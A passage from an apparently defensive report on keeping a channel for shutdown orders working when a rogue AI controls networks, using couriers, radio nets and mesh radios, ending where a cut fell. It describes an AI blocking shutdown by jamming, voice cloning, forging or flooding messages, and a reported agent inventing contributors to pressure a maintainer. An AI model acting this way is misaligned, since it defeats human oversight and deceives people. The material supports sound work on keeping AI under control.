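An official document can support an introduction by establishing a person's name, but it doesn't show their loyalty. Few people know what a genuine foreign passport looks like. At a Debian conference in 2006, the developer Martin Krafft presented an identity card from the "Transnational Republic", which is not a state, and some participants accepted it. Matching a stranger to a photograph is also difficult. When the psychologist David White and colleagues tested Australian passport officers in 2014, the officers accepted 14% of photographs that showed someone other than the person in front of them.

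A document sent over a network is even weaker evidence of identity. In Hong Kong, volunteers offered protesters lifts, and group administrators checked the drivers' licence details online before referring the drivers to protesters. Albrecht and colleagues heard of several cases in which undercover police posed as drivers and made arrests. Protesters used the scheme anyway because they thought public transport was more dangerous.

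*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that would let people prove online that they are human without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government, would give each person at most one credential, and cryptography would prevent websites from linking one use of it to another. The proposal relies on current AI systems being unable to pass as human in person or break modern cryptography.

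Such a credential would make it harder to create crowds of fake people. In an incident that AISI reported, an AI agent invented several contributors to pressure a software maintainer. It would have needed several real people's credentials to do this, though it could still have bought, borrowed or stolen them. An attacker who corrupted an issuer could create as many credentials as they wanted, and issuers would gain considerable power over who can take part in online life. People without identity documents or a suitable phone could be left out.

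The data-centre operator needs to know whether the caller is the director, but a valid credential shows only that some human is involved, and that person might be reading out an AI's instructions.

### Couriers

If the director can't travel, he can send a courier. The operator has to recognise the courier, since an attacker can send one too, so it is best to send someone she has met before. Otherwise, the director and the operator can tear a card in two at an earlier meeting and each keep half, and the courier can bring the director's half. This is less secure than sending someone she knows, because a thief who robs the courier can use the half card to pose as the courier.

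A fingerprint has to arrive unaltered but need not stay secret, so the director can send the same one with two couriers on different routes. If one courier changes it, the operator will see that the copies differ. Sending two copies of a secret sheet would give a thief two chances to steal it, so the director can instead split each secret number into two parts that look random. To send 2318, he gives 7402 to one courier and 4916 to the other. The operator adds them to get 12318 and drops the leading 1. One part alone reveals nothing about the number, but an attacker who recruits both couriers learns it.

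Governments have relied on couriers even for their fastest links. When the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Moscow–Washington hotline in 1963, each delivered its secret encryption tapes through its embassy in the other's capital. But a courier can lead an enemy to the recipient. Osama bin Laden avoided phones and the internet, and the CIA found him by tracking the man who carried his messages.

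The other limit is speed. A courier averaging 80 kilometres an hour takes seven and a half hours to drive 600 kilometres, which is fast enough to deliver next month's tables but too slow for an order to shut down a model that is copying itself elsewhere.

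## Amateur and shortwave radio

A radio signal arrives in milliseconds, rather than the day a courier needs. Two people with radios, antennas and charged batteries can talk without a phone company, an internet provider or a power grid, so radio can stay out-of-band even in Case 3. Many of the people equipped to do this are radio amateurs, or hams. These hobbyists pass an exam to get a government licence to transmit on frequencies set aside for them.

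An attacker also cannot silently delete or change a message sent over the air. It can listen and transmit, but to block the director's order it has to drown out the signal with noise, which the operator will probably hear. If the message passes through a machine the attacker controls, the attacker can again delete or change it silently.

### Hidden dependence on networks and power

The most common such machine is a repeater, a station on a hill or tower that receives a weak signal and retransmits it more strongly. Some repeaters are independent, while others connect over the internet through systems such as EchoLink, and a person using a handset can't hear the difference. During Hurricane Helene in 2024, Florida's emergency plan relied on a statewide set of linked repeaters. ARRL's *Helene* (2024), a log kept by the US association of radio amateurs, includes the plan's warning that losing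 one microwave link could stop a transmission from reaching the central routing point.

Winlink, which carries email by radio, has a similar weakness. A message normally travels by radio to a volunteer's gateway station and then over the internet to Winlink's servers. In Case 3 the director and the operator should use its peer-to-peer mode, which connects their two stations directly. Each station still needs a computer, which could change the text before transmission if compromised. JS8Call, a program for typing short messages over very weak signals, also needs a computer, and the computer's clock, usually set over the internet, must be accurate to within about two seconds. A plain voice or Morse radio needs neither a computer nor an accurate clock.

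Power is the other common weak point. Firefighters in Black Mountain, North Carolina, switched to backup VHF channels when their main radio system became overloaded during Hurricane Helene. Then the generator at the mountaintop repeater failed and its battery ran out, according to Public Radio East's *Hurricane Helene took down first responders' primary radio network* (2025). A charity later donated a 400-watt solar panel, which should keep the repeater running for two or three days.

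A 100-watt shortwave set typically draws about 20 amps while transmitting and 1 amp while listening. Transmitting for ten minutes of every hour and listening for the rest would empty a 100 amp-hour battery in about a day.

### How far a signal reaches

Handsets usually work at VHF (30 to 300 MHz) or UHF (300 to 3,000 MHz), where signals travel roughly in straight lines. Over flat ground, the distance in kilometres from an antenna to its radio horizon is about 4.12 × √h, where h is the antenna's height in metres. The maximum range between two stations is the sum of their horizon distances. Two people holding handsets 1.5 metres above the ground can communicate from at most 10 kilometres apart, while a handset can reach a repeater 600 metres above the surrounding land from up to 106 kilometres away. Hills and buildings usually shorten both distances. DCReport's *Phones Failed After Helene,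 But Amateur Radio Operators Summoned Help and Supplies* gives 10 to 25 miles (16 to 40 kilometres) as the usual distance to a repeater for GMRS, a US family radio service that requires a licence but no exam.

HF radio, also called shortwave, covers 3 to 30 MHz and can reach past the horizon in three ways. A ground wave follows the earth's surface for some tens of kilometres. The other two ways use the ionosphere, a layer of charged particles that begins about 60 kilometres above the ground and can return signals to earth. A low horizontal wire sends the signal almost straight up, and it comes down over a circle several hundred kilometres wide, including valleys that no straight path reaches. An antenna that radiates towards the horizon makes the signal come down much further away, which amateurs call skip. Skip leaves a silent zone between the end of the ground wave and the place where the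 signal lands, so a station in another country may hear the director clearly while one in the next town hears nothing.

| Path | Typical range | Typical power | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handset to handset | 1 to 10 km | 5 W | An hour's practice |
| Handset through a repeater | 15 to 100 km | 5 W | The repeater's settings and a repeater that still works |
| HF ground wave | Up to about 80 km over land | 10 to 100 W | A vertical antenna |
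| HF, almost straight up | Up to about 400 km | 10 to 100 W | A low wire about 20 m long at 7 MHz |
| HF skip | About 500 km to several thousand | 5 to 100 W | Experience of changing conditions |

The director would probably use skip by day to cover the 600 kilometres that the courier drove. The right frequency changes with the hour because the ionosphere reflects higher frequencies in daylight, so a link tested only at noon may fail at three in the morning. During Helene, Florida's stations listened for Winlink messages at 7.197 MHz in the daytime and 3.940 MHz at night.

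### How long an order takes

Suppose the order is 100 words long, or about 600 characters with spaces. The speeds below are typical for a practised operator and a clear channel.

| Method | Words per minute | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Voice, while the receiver writes it down | 20 | 5 min |
| Morse | 15 | 6 min 40 s |
| JS8Call, normal speed | 16 | 6 min 15 s |
| JS8Call, slow speed | 8 | 12 min 30 s |

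Reading the order back by voice adds about a minute. JS8Call's slow mode takes longest, but its signal can be received when it is hundreds of times weaker than the noise in a voice channel. The operator needs little skill beyond typing. Morse also works with weak signals, but takes months to learn. On a good HF path, Winlink might carry 1,000 bits a second, so the whole order would take about five seconds once the stations had connected.

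A short order is much quicker to send and leaves fewer words to mishear. The numbered order in the earlier example (12, 417, 6830) takes only 13 seconds in Morse at the same speed, including its authentication tag.

### Running a net

When several stations share a frequency, they form a net. One of them, the control station, decides who speaks. A typical session goes like this:

1. Control opens the net at the agreed time and asks for urgent messages first.
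2. Each station gives its call sign, the letters and digits that its licence assigns to it, and says what messages it has.
3. Control puts the most urgent first and tells the two stations concerned to talk, often on another frequency so that the rest can continue.
4. The sender reads from a written form, and the receiver copies the message onto an identical one.
5. The receiver asks for any missing words and then confirms receipt.

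American amateurs use a form called the radiogram, which has spaces for a message number, an urgency level, the originating station, a word count, the time and date, the addressee, the text and a signature. The word count helps the receiving operator detect dropped words, but it doesn't protect against forgery, because a forger can also supply a correct count.

Operators need to have times and frequencies on paper before the emergency. In 2024 the Hurricane Watch Net, a group of US amateurs who collect storm reports, announced that it would open at 10 a.m. on 14.325 MHz and stay there until the signal faded at night, with a second net on 7.268 MHz. WGCU's *Amateur Radio Operators Stepped In To Help Communications With Puerto Rico* (2017) describes how, that year, one volunteer in Puerto Rico called the mainland twice a day and another in Pittsburgh answered. Two sessions a day save batteries,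 but a message that just misses one may wait twelve hours. A data centre could instead listen for the first five minutes of every hour.

A net can also pass messages through strangers. The director can give his order to an amateur near him, who relays it to another near the data centre, who brings it to the gate on paper. The operator needn't trust either amateur, since the tag would expose a changed order. But the check also fails if one of them makes an honest copying mistake, such as writing "hall 3" for "hall 2".

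### What the law allows

US rule 47 CFR 97.113 (reproduced by FindLaw) bars amateurs from sending "messages encoded for the purpose of obscuring their meaning". The Federal Register (2006) traces this ban to an international rule, agreed in a 2003 revision, that covers transmissions between amateurs in different countries. The same revision allowed amateurs to carry international messages for other people in an emergency.

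In 2013 an amateur, Don Rolph, asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator, to permit encryption of sensitive information during emergency operations and training. The FCC dismissed his request in *Petition for Rulemaking to Amend Part 97 of the Commission's Rules* (2013), arguing mainly that amateurs police their own frequencies by listening, and can't do so if they don't understand what they hear. It also found no sign that the ban on encryption was hampering emergency work, and noted that almost no public safety agencies had supported Rolph. However, one commenter said that talks about providing back-up communications for a hospital had broken down over encryption.

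The FCC's argument doesn't apply to an order sent in plain words with a tag at the end, since every listener still understands the order. The tag therefore seems lawful, although the 2013 decision doesn't mention tags. The reply letters from a challenge table seem acceptable for the same reason. A number such as 417 is harder to defend if only two people know that it means "shut down hall 2". Publishing the list of orders solves this without weakening the tag. A duress reply has a hidden meaning and may break the rule outside a real emergency.

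Digital modes raise a similar question even without encryption. ARRL's *FCC Asked to Clarify Amateur Rules Governing Encrypted or Encoded Messages* (2019) reports that New York University asked the FCC in 2019 to declare that the ban on encryption covered any message that others could not readily decode over the air. The petition also discussed software for reading Winlink traffic. ARRL (2019) opposed the petition, arguing that its wording was vague and could weaken the ban. Rules published by eCFR let the FCC order a station to stop using an unspecified digital code or to keep a readable record of everything it sends in that code.

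Another US rule, 47 CFR 97.403, makes a broad exception for emergencies: when normal communication systems are not available, amateurs may use any means of radio communication they have to meet essential needs connected with the immediate safety of life and protection of property. This exception fits Case 1 well. In Case 3 the phones still work, and it is unclear whether a network full of impostors counts as "not available".

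The larger obstacle for a company is that section 97.113 also bars amateurs from communicating on behalf of their employer, except during limited drills. The director and the operator couldn't use amateur frequencies for routine business, even if both were licensed. Their company could instead license its own business radio channels, where US rules allow encryption.

Other countries have different rules on coded signals. Canadian regulations let amateurs use only "a code or cipher that is not secret", which might prohibit a tag made with secret numbers, even though the order is readable. Australia's licence conditions have allowed encoded signals during emergency-service operations and related training, which is close to what Rolph wanted.

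### Hurricane Maria, 2017

Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017. ARRL's *Red Cross Asks Puerto Rico Amateur Radio Volunteer Team Members to Stay* (2017) reports that three weeks later about 19% of mobile phone sites were working and 15% of customers had power. Local amateurs had been on the air from the start, including some whose homes were damaged. At the Red Cross's request, ARRL recruited more operators from the mainland. Over 350 people volunteered and 22 went, according to Lindquist (2017) in *“Force of 50” Makes its Mark on Puerto Rico*.

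The amateur radio volunteers arrived in Puerto Rico around the beginning of October to collect messages from survivors for their families, but the Red Cross soon moved many of the volunteers to hospitals that had lost all outside contact. One volunteer confirmed that dialysis patients on Vieques had to be evacuated. Two others arranged the transfer of four critical patients after both generators at a hospital failed. On Culebra, however, a doctor used a satellite phone to arrange transport for a burned woman, and the amateur there used his radio to find her family. When the volunteers left, the hospitals begged them to stay, although the hospitals also had satellite phones by then, and ten operators from SHARES, a US government HF programme, took over (ARRL's *“Force of 50” Volunteers’ Puerto Rico Hurricane Recovery Mission Ends* (2017) quotes a volunteer on this).

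Capacity was very limited. ARRL's *Caribbean Emergency Weather Network Handling High Volume of Post-Storm Traffic* (2017) reports that a Caribbean net had "a handful of stations" handling urgent messages for a million or more people, and that it stopped taking enquiries about relatives over the air. Poor conditions left Dominica with no direct HF path to the United States at the time. A Salvation Army net ran for 167 hours over 22 days, an average of under eight hours a day.

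### Hurricane Helene, 2024

Hurricane Helene cut off phone and internet service for most of the 400,000 or more people around Asheville, North Carolina, and 911 failed too. Dan Gitro, an amateur radio operator in another part of the state, used a repeater on Mount Mitchell to ask whether anyone needed anything. Dozens of people answered, he says in This Week in Amateur Radio's *How old tech is being used to remotely help* (2024). He ran the radio net for days.

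DCReport describes two requests made through the same repeater. Justin Hamel, trapped by a landslide, asked someone to tell his mother in Houston that he was safe, and heard back within minutes that she was crying with joy. Thomas Witherspoon asked for supplies for his neighbourhood and received chainsaw chains and coffee the next day. Witherspoon had satellite internet at home throughout but didn't know whom to email for supplies. The repeater connected him to people already organising help.

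Participants told these success stories afterwards, and nobody seems to have counted the messages that failed. HamRadioNow's *The Ad Hoc Helene Nets* (2024) says that the improvised nets at first carried many enquiries from outside the area, and its presenters thought most of these could not be delivered. The clearest figure comes from the Hurricane Watch Net, which forwarded over 100 weather reports in 25 hours, or about four an hour.

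The storm disrupted radio too. ARRL's *Ham Radio Serving Southeast US Recovery Efforts* (2024) reports that amateurs in Tennessee had to donate and deliver batteries to restore an important repeater. In a draft plan, local planner Sara Nichols found that many communication systems that officials had considered backups for each other shared the same infrastructure. She also described radio as the main reliable method of communication during the storm.

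### The Iberian blackout, 2025

On 28 April 2025 the power failed across Spain and Portugal. Portugal's mobile base stations have batteries that last two to eight hours, according to INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*, and many areas had no power for longer than that. IARU Region 1's *Radio amateurs respond to power outages in Spain and Portugal* reports that amateurs set up nets on repeaters and HF emergency frequencies. In the Galician city of Vigo, the batteries of the official communications network ran out and the emergency number 112 failed for several hours. Fifty volunteers from REMER, Spain's civil protection radio network, helped to provide communications, according to the local site VigoÉ.

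Just listening was useful too, and anyone can do it without a licence. In The SWLing Post's *Blackout in Europe* (2025), one man describes finding several Spanish stations missing from the FM band, then tuning to amateurs near 7.1 MHz and learning from them that the blackout also covered Portugal. But he had no way to check what he heard, and an attacker could have misled him.

Spain's response has concentrated on the phone network. In June 2026 the government said it would require operators to maintain mobile coverage for four hours during a blackout (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, *Óscar López anuncia que el Gobierno obligará a mantener la cobertura móvil*, 2026). This would help in Case 1 for those four hours, but in Case 3 it would keep the hostile network running.

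### Eavesdropping, direction finding and jamming

All three disasters were Case 1 emergencies, so they show how well radio works when almost everyone wants it to work. Even then, someone deliberately interfered with the Caribbean net on 21 September 2017, while it was handling life-and-death messages from Dominica.

An AI can easily eavesdrop on distant stations without its own antenna, because hobbyists have put many receivers on the internet. After Hurricanes Maria and Helene, supporters of the radio nets streamed them on YouTube. Amateurs should assume that the attacker hears every word, and choose what they send accordingly.

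An attacker can also find a transmitter by measuring the direction of its signal from two places and seeing where the lines cross. At a distance of 50 kilometres, a two-degree error puts each line off by about 1.7 kilometres. Being located matters more for the director, who may be hiding, than for a data centre, whose address is rarely secret. A person turning an antenna by hand will have much more trouble finding him if he transmits for 13 seconds instead of seven minutes. Automatic direction finders need only a moment, so he should also transmit well away from where he sleeps.

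Jamming depends on power and distance. Suppose the director transmits with 5 watts from 1 kilometre away from the receiver, and the jammer is 10 kilometres away from it. In open space a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance, so the jammer needs 500 watts to match his signal there, and hills in between would raise that figure. On a long HF path both signals may come from hundreds of kilometres away, and the director loses the advantage of being closer. Operators usually respond by moving to the next frequency on a paper list that both sides hold, or by shortening the path.

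The operator may not be able to tell jamming from poor ionospheric conditions, so her instructions should specify how to respond to missed contacts. If missing two scheduled contacts triggers a shutdown, an attacker can cause one by jamming, but if it triggers nothing, an attacker can jam the signal to prevent a shutdown by blocking the order.

Some amateur stations allow remote control, so an AI could transmit through them from the far side of the world. During Maria, operators used one on St Lucia over the internet to reach nets that they couldn't hear from home. An intruder who took over such stations would have transmitters in many countries, and an internet-linked repeater would broadcast an AI's voice without any break-in. False requests could also overwhelm a net. Dozens of real callers kept Gitro busy, and thousands of invented ones could keep an urgent order from getting through.

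### Call signs and false stations

Amateurs must give their call signs on the air, and people who talk every week come to treat a call sign and a voice as an identity. But everyone on the frequency hears the call sign, and the FCC publishes each American one with its holder's name, so an impostor can simply say someone else's. The rules already forbid false identification, but that is unlikely to stop an attacker who is trying to prevent a shutdown. The FCC turned down a petition for a specific ban on the false use of call signs, according to ARRL's *FCC Denies Petitions on Call Sign Usage, Expanded Privileges*.

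A familiar voice on the radio adds little evidence of identity, since fading and static hide a voice clone's flaws at least as well as a phone line does. Most handsets use FM, and an FM receiver usually locks onto the stronger of two signals and suppresses the other. An impostor with a stronger signal could therefore replace the real director mid-sentence, and the operator might hear only a click.

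Radio offers one defence that a phone call lacks, because the real director may be listening and can object if he hears someone using his call sign to cancel the shutdown. The attacker can avoid this by using a frequency the director isn't monitoring or by sending a skip signal whose silent zone covers him. If the director does object, the operator hears two men with the same voice, each calling the other an impostor. She should act on neither man's order until he passes a challenge for it or sends it with a valid tag.

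## Mesh radio and phone-to-phone networks

In a mesh network, each device automatically passes on messages for others, with no central tower or server. A shortwave net needs practised people to pass messages along, but anyone who can send a text message can learn to use a mesh network in a few minutes, and they usually don't need a licence.

Some meshes use LoRa (short for "long range"), a slow but robust kind of radio that carries short texts over several kilometres on licence-free frequencies. A LoRa device fits in a pocket and transmits with a fraction of a watt. Most owners connect it to a phone to type and read messages. Software for these devices includes Meshtastic, MeshCore and Reticulum. Other meshes need only phones. Apps such as Bridgefy, Bitchat and Briar link them over Bluetooth, which reaches some tens of metres.

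### How a message crosses a mesh

The simplest method is flooding, in which every device repeats whatever it hears. In *Why Meshtastic Uses Managed Flood Routing*, the developers TheBentern and GUVWAF describe a more economical version:

1. The sender's radio gives the message an identifying number and a hop limit, which is the number of times other radios may repeat it. Meshtastic's usual limit is three and its maximum is seven.
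2. Each radio that receives the message looks up its number in a list of recent messages and drops it if the number is already there. This duplicate suppression stops messages from circulating for ever.
3. If the message is new, the radio waits briefly. Meshtastic sets the wait by signal strength, so distant radios tend to go first and carry the message furthest.
4. If the radio hears another one repeat the message in the meantime, it stays silent. Otherwise it lowers the hop limit by one and repeats the message.
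5. A radio that receives a message with a hop limit of zero does not repeat it.

MeshCore needs fewer repeats. According to Root.cz's *MeshCore*, a New Zealand emergency manager and a programmer developed it after Cyclone Gabrielle, having run into Meshtastic's technical limits. Only dedicated repeaters relay messages, usually from hills, towers or chimneys. EastMesh, a community wiki, explains that the first message between two people floods the network, and each repeater adds a short identifier to it. The recipient's device sends the list of identifiers back, and later messages follow the same route. If no acknowledgement arrives, the sender's device floods the network again.

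Reticulum can combine LoRa with other links, such as Wi-Fi and amateur packet radio, in one network. Each address is a short string computed from a public key, so nobody can claim an address without the matching private key.

All these methods need an unbroken chain of devices at the moment of sending. Phone apps often add store-and-forward, in which a phone keeps a message until it comes within range of another phone that can carry it further. Bitchat, for example, relays copies through a crowd for up to seven hops and can hold a message for someone who is temporarily out of range. Briar passes a private message only between the two contacts' own phones. Store-and-forward delivery can be slow. *FoSAM* (2026), a proposal for secure messaging between nearby devices, describes an earlier system, Moby, whose designers expected delivery to take days or weeks.

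### How far a mesh reaches

LoRa can pick up signals much weaker than the background noise. *Resilience Analysis in Off-Grid LoRa Mesh Networks* (2026) tested this by connecting Meshtastic radios through devices that weaken a signal by an exact amount. At the slowest setting, the radios could still decode signals 18 decibels below the noise, or about a sixtieth of its power, but reception failed abruptly when signals were slightly weaker. A voice channel becomes scratchy before it disappears, but a LoRa link can stop working without warning if a parked lorry obstructs the signal.

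Buildings reduce the range considerably. Help Net Security's *New system aims to keep people connected when networks fail* describes a test with ten devices in Zürich, and *Bridging Technical Capability and User Accessibility* (2025) reports its best result, a range of up to 1.2 kilometres with 92% of packets delivered. Ching Fu-hsiang, a Taiwanese drone engineer interviewed by Domino Theory, puts the range at about 200 metres in dense cities and dozens of kilometres in open terrain. Antenna height probably explains much of the difference.

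A message with Meshtastic's maximum of seven repeats would cross eight links, which at 1.2 kilometres per link is less than 10 kilometres. If it followed a single chain of radios and each link worked 92% of the time, it would arrive about half the time (0.92^8) without resending. Hilltop repeaters do much better, but neither kind of mesh is likely to cover the 600 kilometres between the director and the operator. A mesh could carry the order for the last few kilometres, from a radio amateur's house to the data centre, or let the operator reach colleagues around the town.

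### How quickly a channel fills

LoRa sends data as sweeps across a band of frequencies. A number called the spreading factor sets how long each sweep lasts and how many bits it carries, and the coding rate is the share of the bits left for data after error correction. The data rate is:

spreading factor × bandwidth / 2^(spreading factor) × coding rate

A common Meshtastic setting, LongFast, has a spreading factor of 11, a bandwidth of 250 kHz and a coding rate of 4/5. That gives a data rate of 11 × 250,000 / 2,048 × 0.8, or about 1,070 bits a second. A 200-byte message is 1,600 bits, so it takes 1.5 seconds to send, or about 1.7 with the signals that let a receiver lock on.

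Every repeat takes another 1.7 seconds on the same channel. Suppose 500 people in a city use radios within range of each other, and each message is sent ten times in total (both numbers are invented). Each message then occupies the channel for 17 seconds, so with perfect timing the channel could carry about 210 messages an hour, or one per person every two and a half hours.

Real radios don't take perfect turns. When stations transmit at random without listening first, collisions limit useful traffic to about 18% of the time, which leaves the city with 39 messages an hour, or one per person every 13 hours. Meshtastic radios do better because they wait for a quiet channel and then for a random extra time, as Meshtastic's *Mesh Broadcast Algorithm* explains. But two radios on opposite sides of a hill can't hear each other, so their transmissions may still collide at a radio on the top.

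Radios also use up airtime by automatically announcing their names, positions and battery levels at regular intervals. If each of the 500 sent one 0.6-second announcement an hour, and each announcement was transmitted ten times, announcements alone would fill 50 minutes of every hour. The developers have added measures to limit this traffic, but a busy mesh still has little room for conversation.

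Published estimates of the limit vary widely because they rest on different assumptions:

- *Dual-Radio BLE-LoRa Hierarchical Mesh for Infrastructure-Free Emergency Communication* (2026) calculates about 30 fifty-byte messages a minute for a LoRa channel of similar speed. This supports 250 devices if Bluetooth handles most local messages. The paper puts Meshtastic's practical limit at 50 to 80 devices.
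- Simon, in *MeshRoute*, simulated 500 devices. Managed flooding delivered 51% of messages, against 76% with a routing method of his own design. He has an interest in the comparison, and nobody seems to have reviewed it independently.
- *A Position- and Energy-Aware Routing Strategy for Subterranean LoRa Mesh Networks* (2025) simulated 17 devices underground. With flooding, delays began to grow once each device sent more than one packet every 2 seconds. With routing this happened at 0.7 seconds, a 185% improvement in capacity. Such rates would be impossible with 1.7-second packets on a single channel, so only the improvement is relevant to a city.

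All three favour sending messages along chosen routes, as MeshCore does after the first message, rather than flooding the network. None measured a crowded city mesh during an emergency, when people would send far more messages than usual.

### Who can read and forge messages

A new Meshtastic radio comes with a main channel whose key is public, so anyone can read messages sent on it. A group can set a private key instead, but the normal encryption does not detect altered messages. Meshtastic acknowledges that an attacker who knows the exact text of a message can replace it without the key. The replacement has to reuse the original's identifying number, so radios that already have the original should drop the replacement.

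Until recently, any member of a private channel could send a message in another member's name. Version 2.8 of the software added digital signatures to messages sent to a whole channel. A signature takes 66 bytes, which lengthens each transmission by about half a second. Packets can't exceed 255 bytes, including a 16-byte header, so the radio leaves out the signature when a message is too long to fit with it. A 200-byte order to shut down hall 2 would go out unsigned.

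Radios also accept unsigned messages by default, so older devices can still take part. A stricter policy, called BALANCED, rejects an unsigned message from a radio known to sign, but only if the message was short enough to carry a signature. A dishonest member could get around this by padding a forged order past that length. The strictest policy rejects every unsigned channel message, including genuine ones too long to carry a signature.

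Meshtastic's *Security Implementation* gives the sizes of its tags, and *MeshCore Protocol Specification*, an independent description of that system, gives MeshCore's.

| Type of message | Tag | Chance that one forgery by an outsider passes |
|---|---|---|
| Meshtastic, default channel | None | Anyone can forge, because the key is public |
| Meshtastic, private channel | None by default | Depends on guessing the original text |
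| Meshtastic, private channel with the optional tag | 12 bytes | 1 in 8 × 10^28 |
| Meshtastic, direct message | 8 bytes | 1 in 2 × 10^19 |
| MeshCore, private channel or direct message | 2 bytes | 1 in 65,536 |

The optional 12-byte tag is experimental, and everyone on the channel has to switch it on. Because it relies on a secret shared by the group, members can still impersonate each other. EastMesh's *Encryption & Authentication* describes the same weakness in MeshCore's channels.

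MeshCore's 2-byte tag is short enough for an attacker to guess by trial and error. The system encrypts a message in separate 16-byte blocks, and identical blocks look identical when encrypted. Suppose one block of an old message contained exactly "SHUT DOWN HALL 2", and an attacker guessed this after learning that the machines had stopped. The attacker could put that encrypted block into a new message without knowing the key, then try every possible tag. At the LongFast speed, a 40-byte packet takes about 0.56 seconds, so finding the right tag would take about five hours on average and about ten at most. Anyone watching the channel would see the flood of traffic, but there may be nobody watching at night.

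A one-time tag calculated on paper solves this problem for the director and the operator, and it fits in an ordinary text message on either system.

Neither Meshtastic nor MeshCore verifies who owns a key, so people need to compare keys in person. A Meshtastic radio accepts the first key it receives for another radio, so an impostor can pose as the director by announcing a key first. MeshCore radios sign their announcements, but anyone can create a key and call it "Director". New Briar contacts can scan codes from each other's screens when they meet. They can also exchange links from a distance, but this is only as safe as the channel that carries the links.

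### The Aarhus trial

In 2026 the Danish city of Aarhus began testing MeshCore as a way to reach local schools when everything else has failed. According to Sattler's *Schools in Denmark may get blackout updates by radio*, the city would tell the schools how long a blackout might last and where to get drinking water. The radios run on batteries and solar panels.

The Danish Emergency Management Agency objected that low bandwidth restricts things like the length of encryption keys, so attackers can break the encryption with "relatively simple methods". Its preliminary view is that government authorities can't use mesh technology in an emergency. Danmarks Radio, the public broadcaster, first reported the dispute. Sattler relied on an account by another site, Militarnyi, so some of the agency's technical meaning may have been lost.

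The agency's point about key length doesn't match the specifications. MeshCore uses 128-bit keys, and Meshtastic uses 128 or 256 bits. A machine that tested a trillion keys a second would need about 10^19 years to try every 128-bit key. The agency would have a much better case if it had meant the tags, which low bandwidth has shortened.

Some channels do have keys that are easy to find. According to the documentation of a MeshCore software library on pkg.go.dev, the public channel's key is well known, and the key for a channel named with a hashtag is calculated from the name. Anyone who guesses the name can read the channel. Meshtastic also lacks forward secrecy, which would prevent a stolen key from unlocking earlier traffic. An attacker could record a channel for a year, then steal one radio and read all of it.

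For Aarhus, secrecy hardly matters, because the city wants everyone to know where the water is. The danger is a false message that sends hundreds of families to the wrong place. If all the schools share one channel key, anyone who steals a radio from one of them can send such a message. A digital signature from the city or a separate one-time sheet for each school would prevent this, although someone would have to deliver new sheets. Capacity is less of a concern. European rules generally allow a transmitter in this part of the band to transmit for at most 10% of the time, which is enough for each repeater to send about 210 full-length messages an hour at the LongFast speed.

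Neuhaus, a municipality in Austria, has been testing a different LoRa system with its residents since September 2025. Residents can use it to report that they are safe, so that rescuers can go where people need them more. According to Kleine Zeitung's *Wir wollen nicht erst im Ernstfall herausfinden, ob etwas funktioniert*, the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich developed the system at a six-figure cost. The municipality scheduled its next large test for 13 November 2026, as part of a regional disaster exercise.

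### Flaws in real systems

Bridgefy shows how badly a mesh app can fail the people who rely on it. Its makers promoted it for protests, and demonstrators in Hong Kong used it in 2019. Albrecht, Blasco and colleagues then took the app apart for *Mesh Messaging in Large-Scale Protests* (2021). As *(In)Security of Mobile Apps in Developing Countries* (2024) summarises, they found that an attacker could:

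- track users and work out who was talking to whom,
- impersonate users, because the app had no effective authentication,
- read private messages by sending altered copies of them and observing how the app reacted,
- disable the network with a "zip bomb", a small compressed file that expands enormously when a phone opens it.

Bridgefy adopted Signal's encryption protocol, which many experts trust. In *Breaking Bridgefy, again* (2022), Eikenberg, Albrecht and Paterson found that they could still read private messages by exploiting a gap between the moment the app checked the recipient and the moment it encrypted the text. *Strong Anonymity for Mesh Messaging* (2022) adds that Signal's protocol does not hide who is communicating with whom, which may be what a police force most wants to know.

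The Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey released the Bitchat app in July 2025. Within days, the security researcher Alex Radocea showed that an attacker could impersonate a contact whom a user had marked as a trusted favourite. Copying the public key that the contact broadcast was enough, because the app never made the other phone prove that it held the matching private key. Dorsey added a warning that nobody outside the project had reviewed the app's security. Later versions use an established protocol that requires proof of the private key, and let users compare key fingerprints.

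A Meshtastic flaw made public in 2025 could have let strangers read each other's direct messages. Some manufacturers had copied a complete software image, including its keys, onto many radios, so different owners had identical key pairs. Some other radios generated keys with too little randomness. The flaw, recorded as CVE-2025-52464, affects versions from 2.5.0 until the fix in 2.6.11. Radios now create their keys only when the owner first sets the region, and they warn the owner if another radio announces the same key. Two people whose own keys differed would not have discovered the problem by comparing fingerprints, even if a third person held a copy of one of their keys.

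### Attacks on the mesh itself

An attacker who can't break the encryption can still use up the channel's airtime. In the 500-person mesh example, one full-length message every 17 seconds would fill the channel, because other people's radios would repeat it ten times. The attacker's transmitter would be on the air for only a tenth of the time. Changing the channel's key does not help, since radios normally relay messages they can't decrypt.

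False nodes are another threat. Most Meshtastic radios keep a list of up to 120 others and drop the oldest and least active when it is full. An attacker can invent enough radios to push the real ones off the list, then announce a real radio's number with a new key. The software now keeps the keys of dropped radios in a second, larger store on most devices, and never drops radios marked as favourites. The operator should therefore check the director's key in person and mark the director's radio as a favourite the same day.

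The radio's number alone is weak proof of identity. It is a 32-bit checksum of the public key, so an attacker who generates about four billion keys can expect to find one with the same number. An ordinary computer could do this in a day or so. MeshCore's repeaters are even easier to imitate because the usual identifier in a route is a single byte, which has only 256 possible values, but MeshCore's *Packet Format* now allows two or three bytes.

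A false relay can also stop a message quietly. Relays have to lower the hop limit, so the signature doesn't cover it. An attacker near the director could immediately repeat the message with a hop limit of zero. Radios that hear this copy won't pass it on, and they may discard as a duplicate any genuine copy that arrives later, unless their software makes an exception for copies with more hops left. The director's radio would hear its message being repeated and stop resending.

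From version 2.8.1, an acknowledgement of a direct message can carry an 8-byte proof that the intended recipient received it. The software also accepts acknowledgements without this proof, so the director has to check for it. A reply from the operator with her own one-time tag is stronger evidence, because it also shows that she has read the order.

The main obstacle for an AI attacking a mesh is that it needs a transmitter nearby. Meshtastic can remove this obstacle because it lets owners link distant meshes by connecting a radio to the internet, and an attacker could send messages through such a link from anywhere. A group that wants an independent channel should turn these links off and ask nearby owners to do the same.

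### Use in protests, shutdowns and drills

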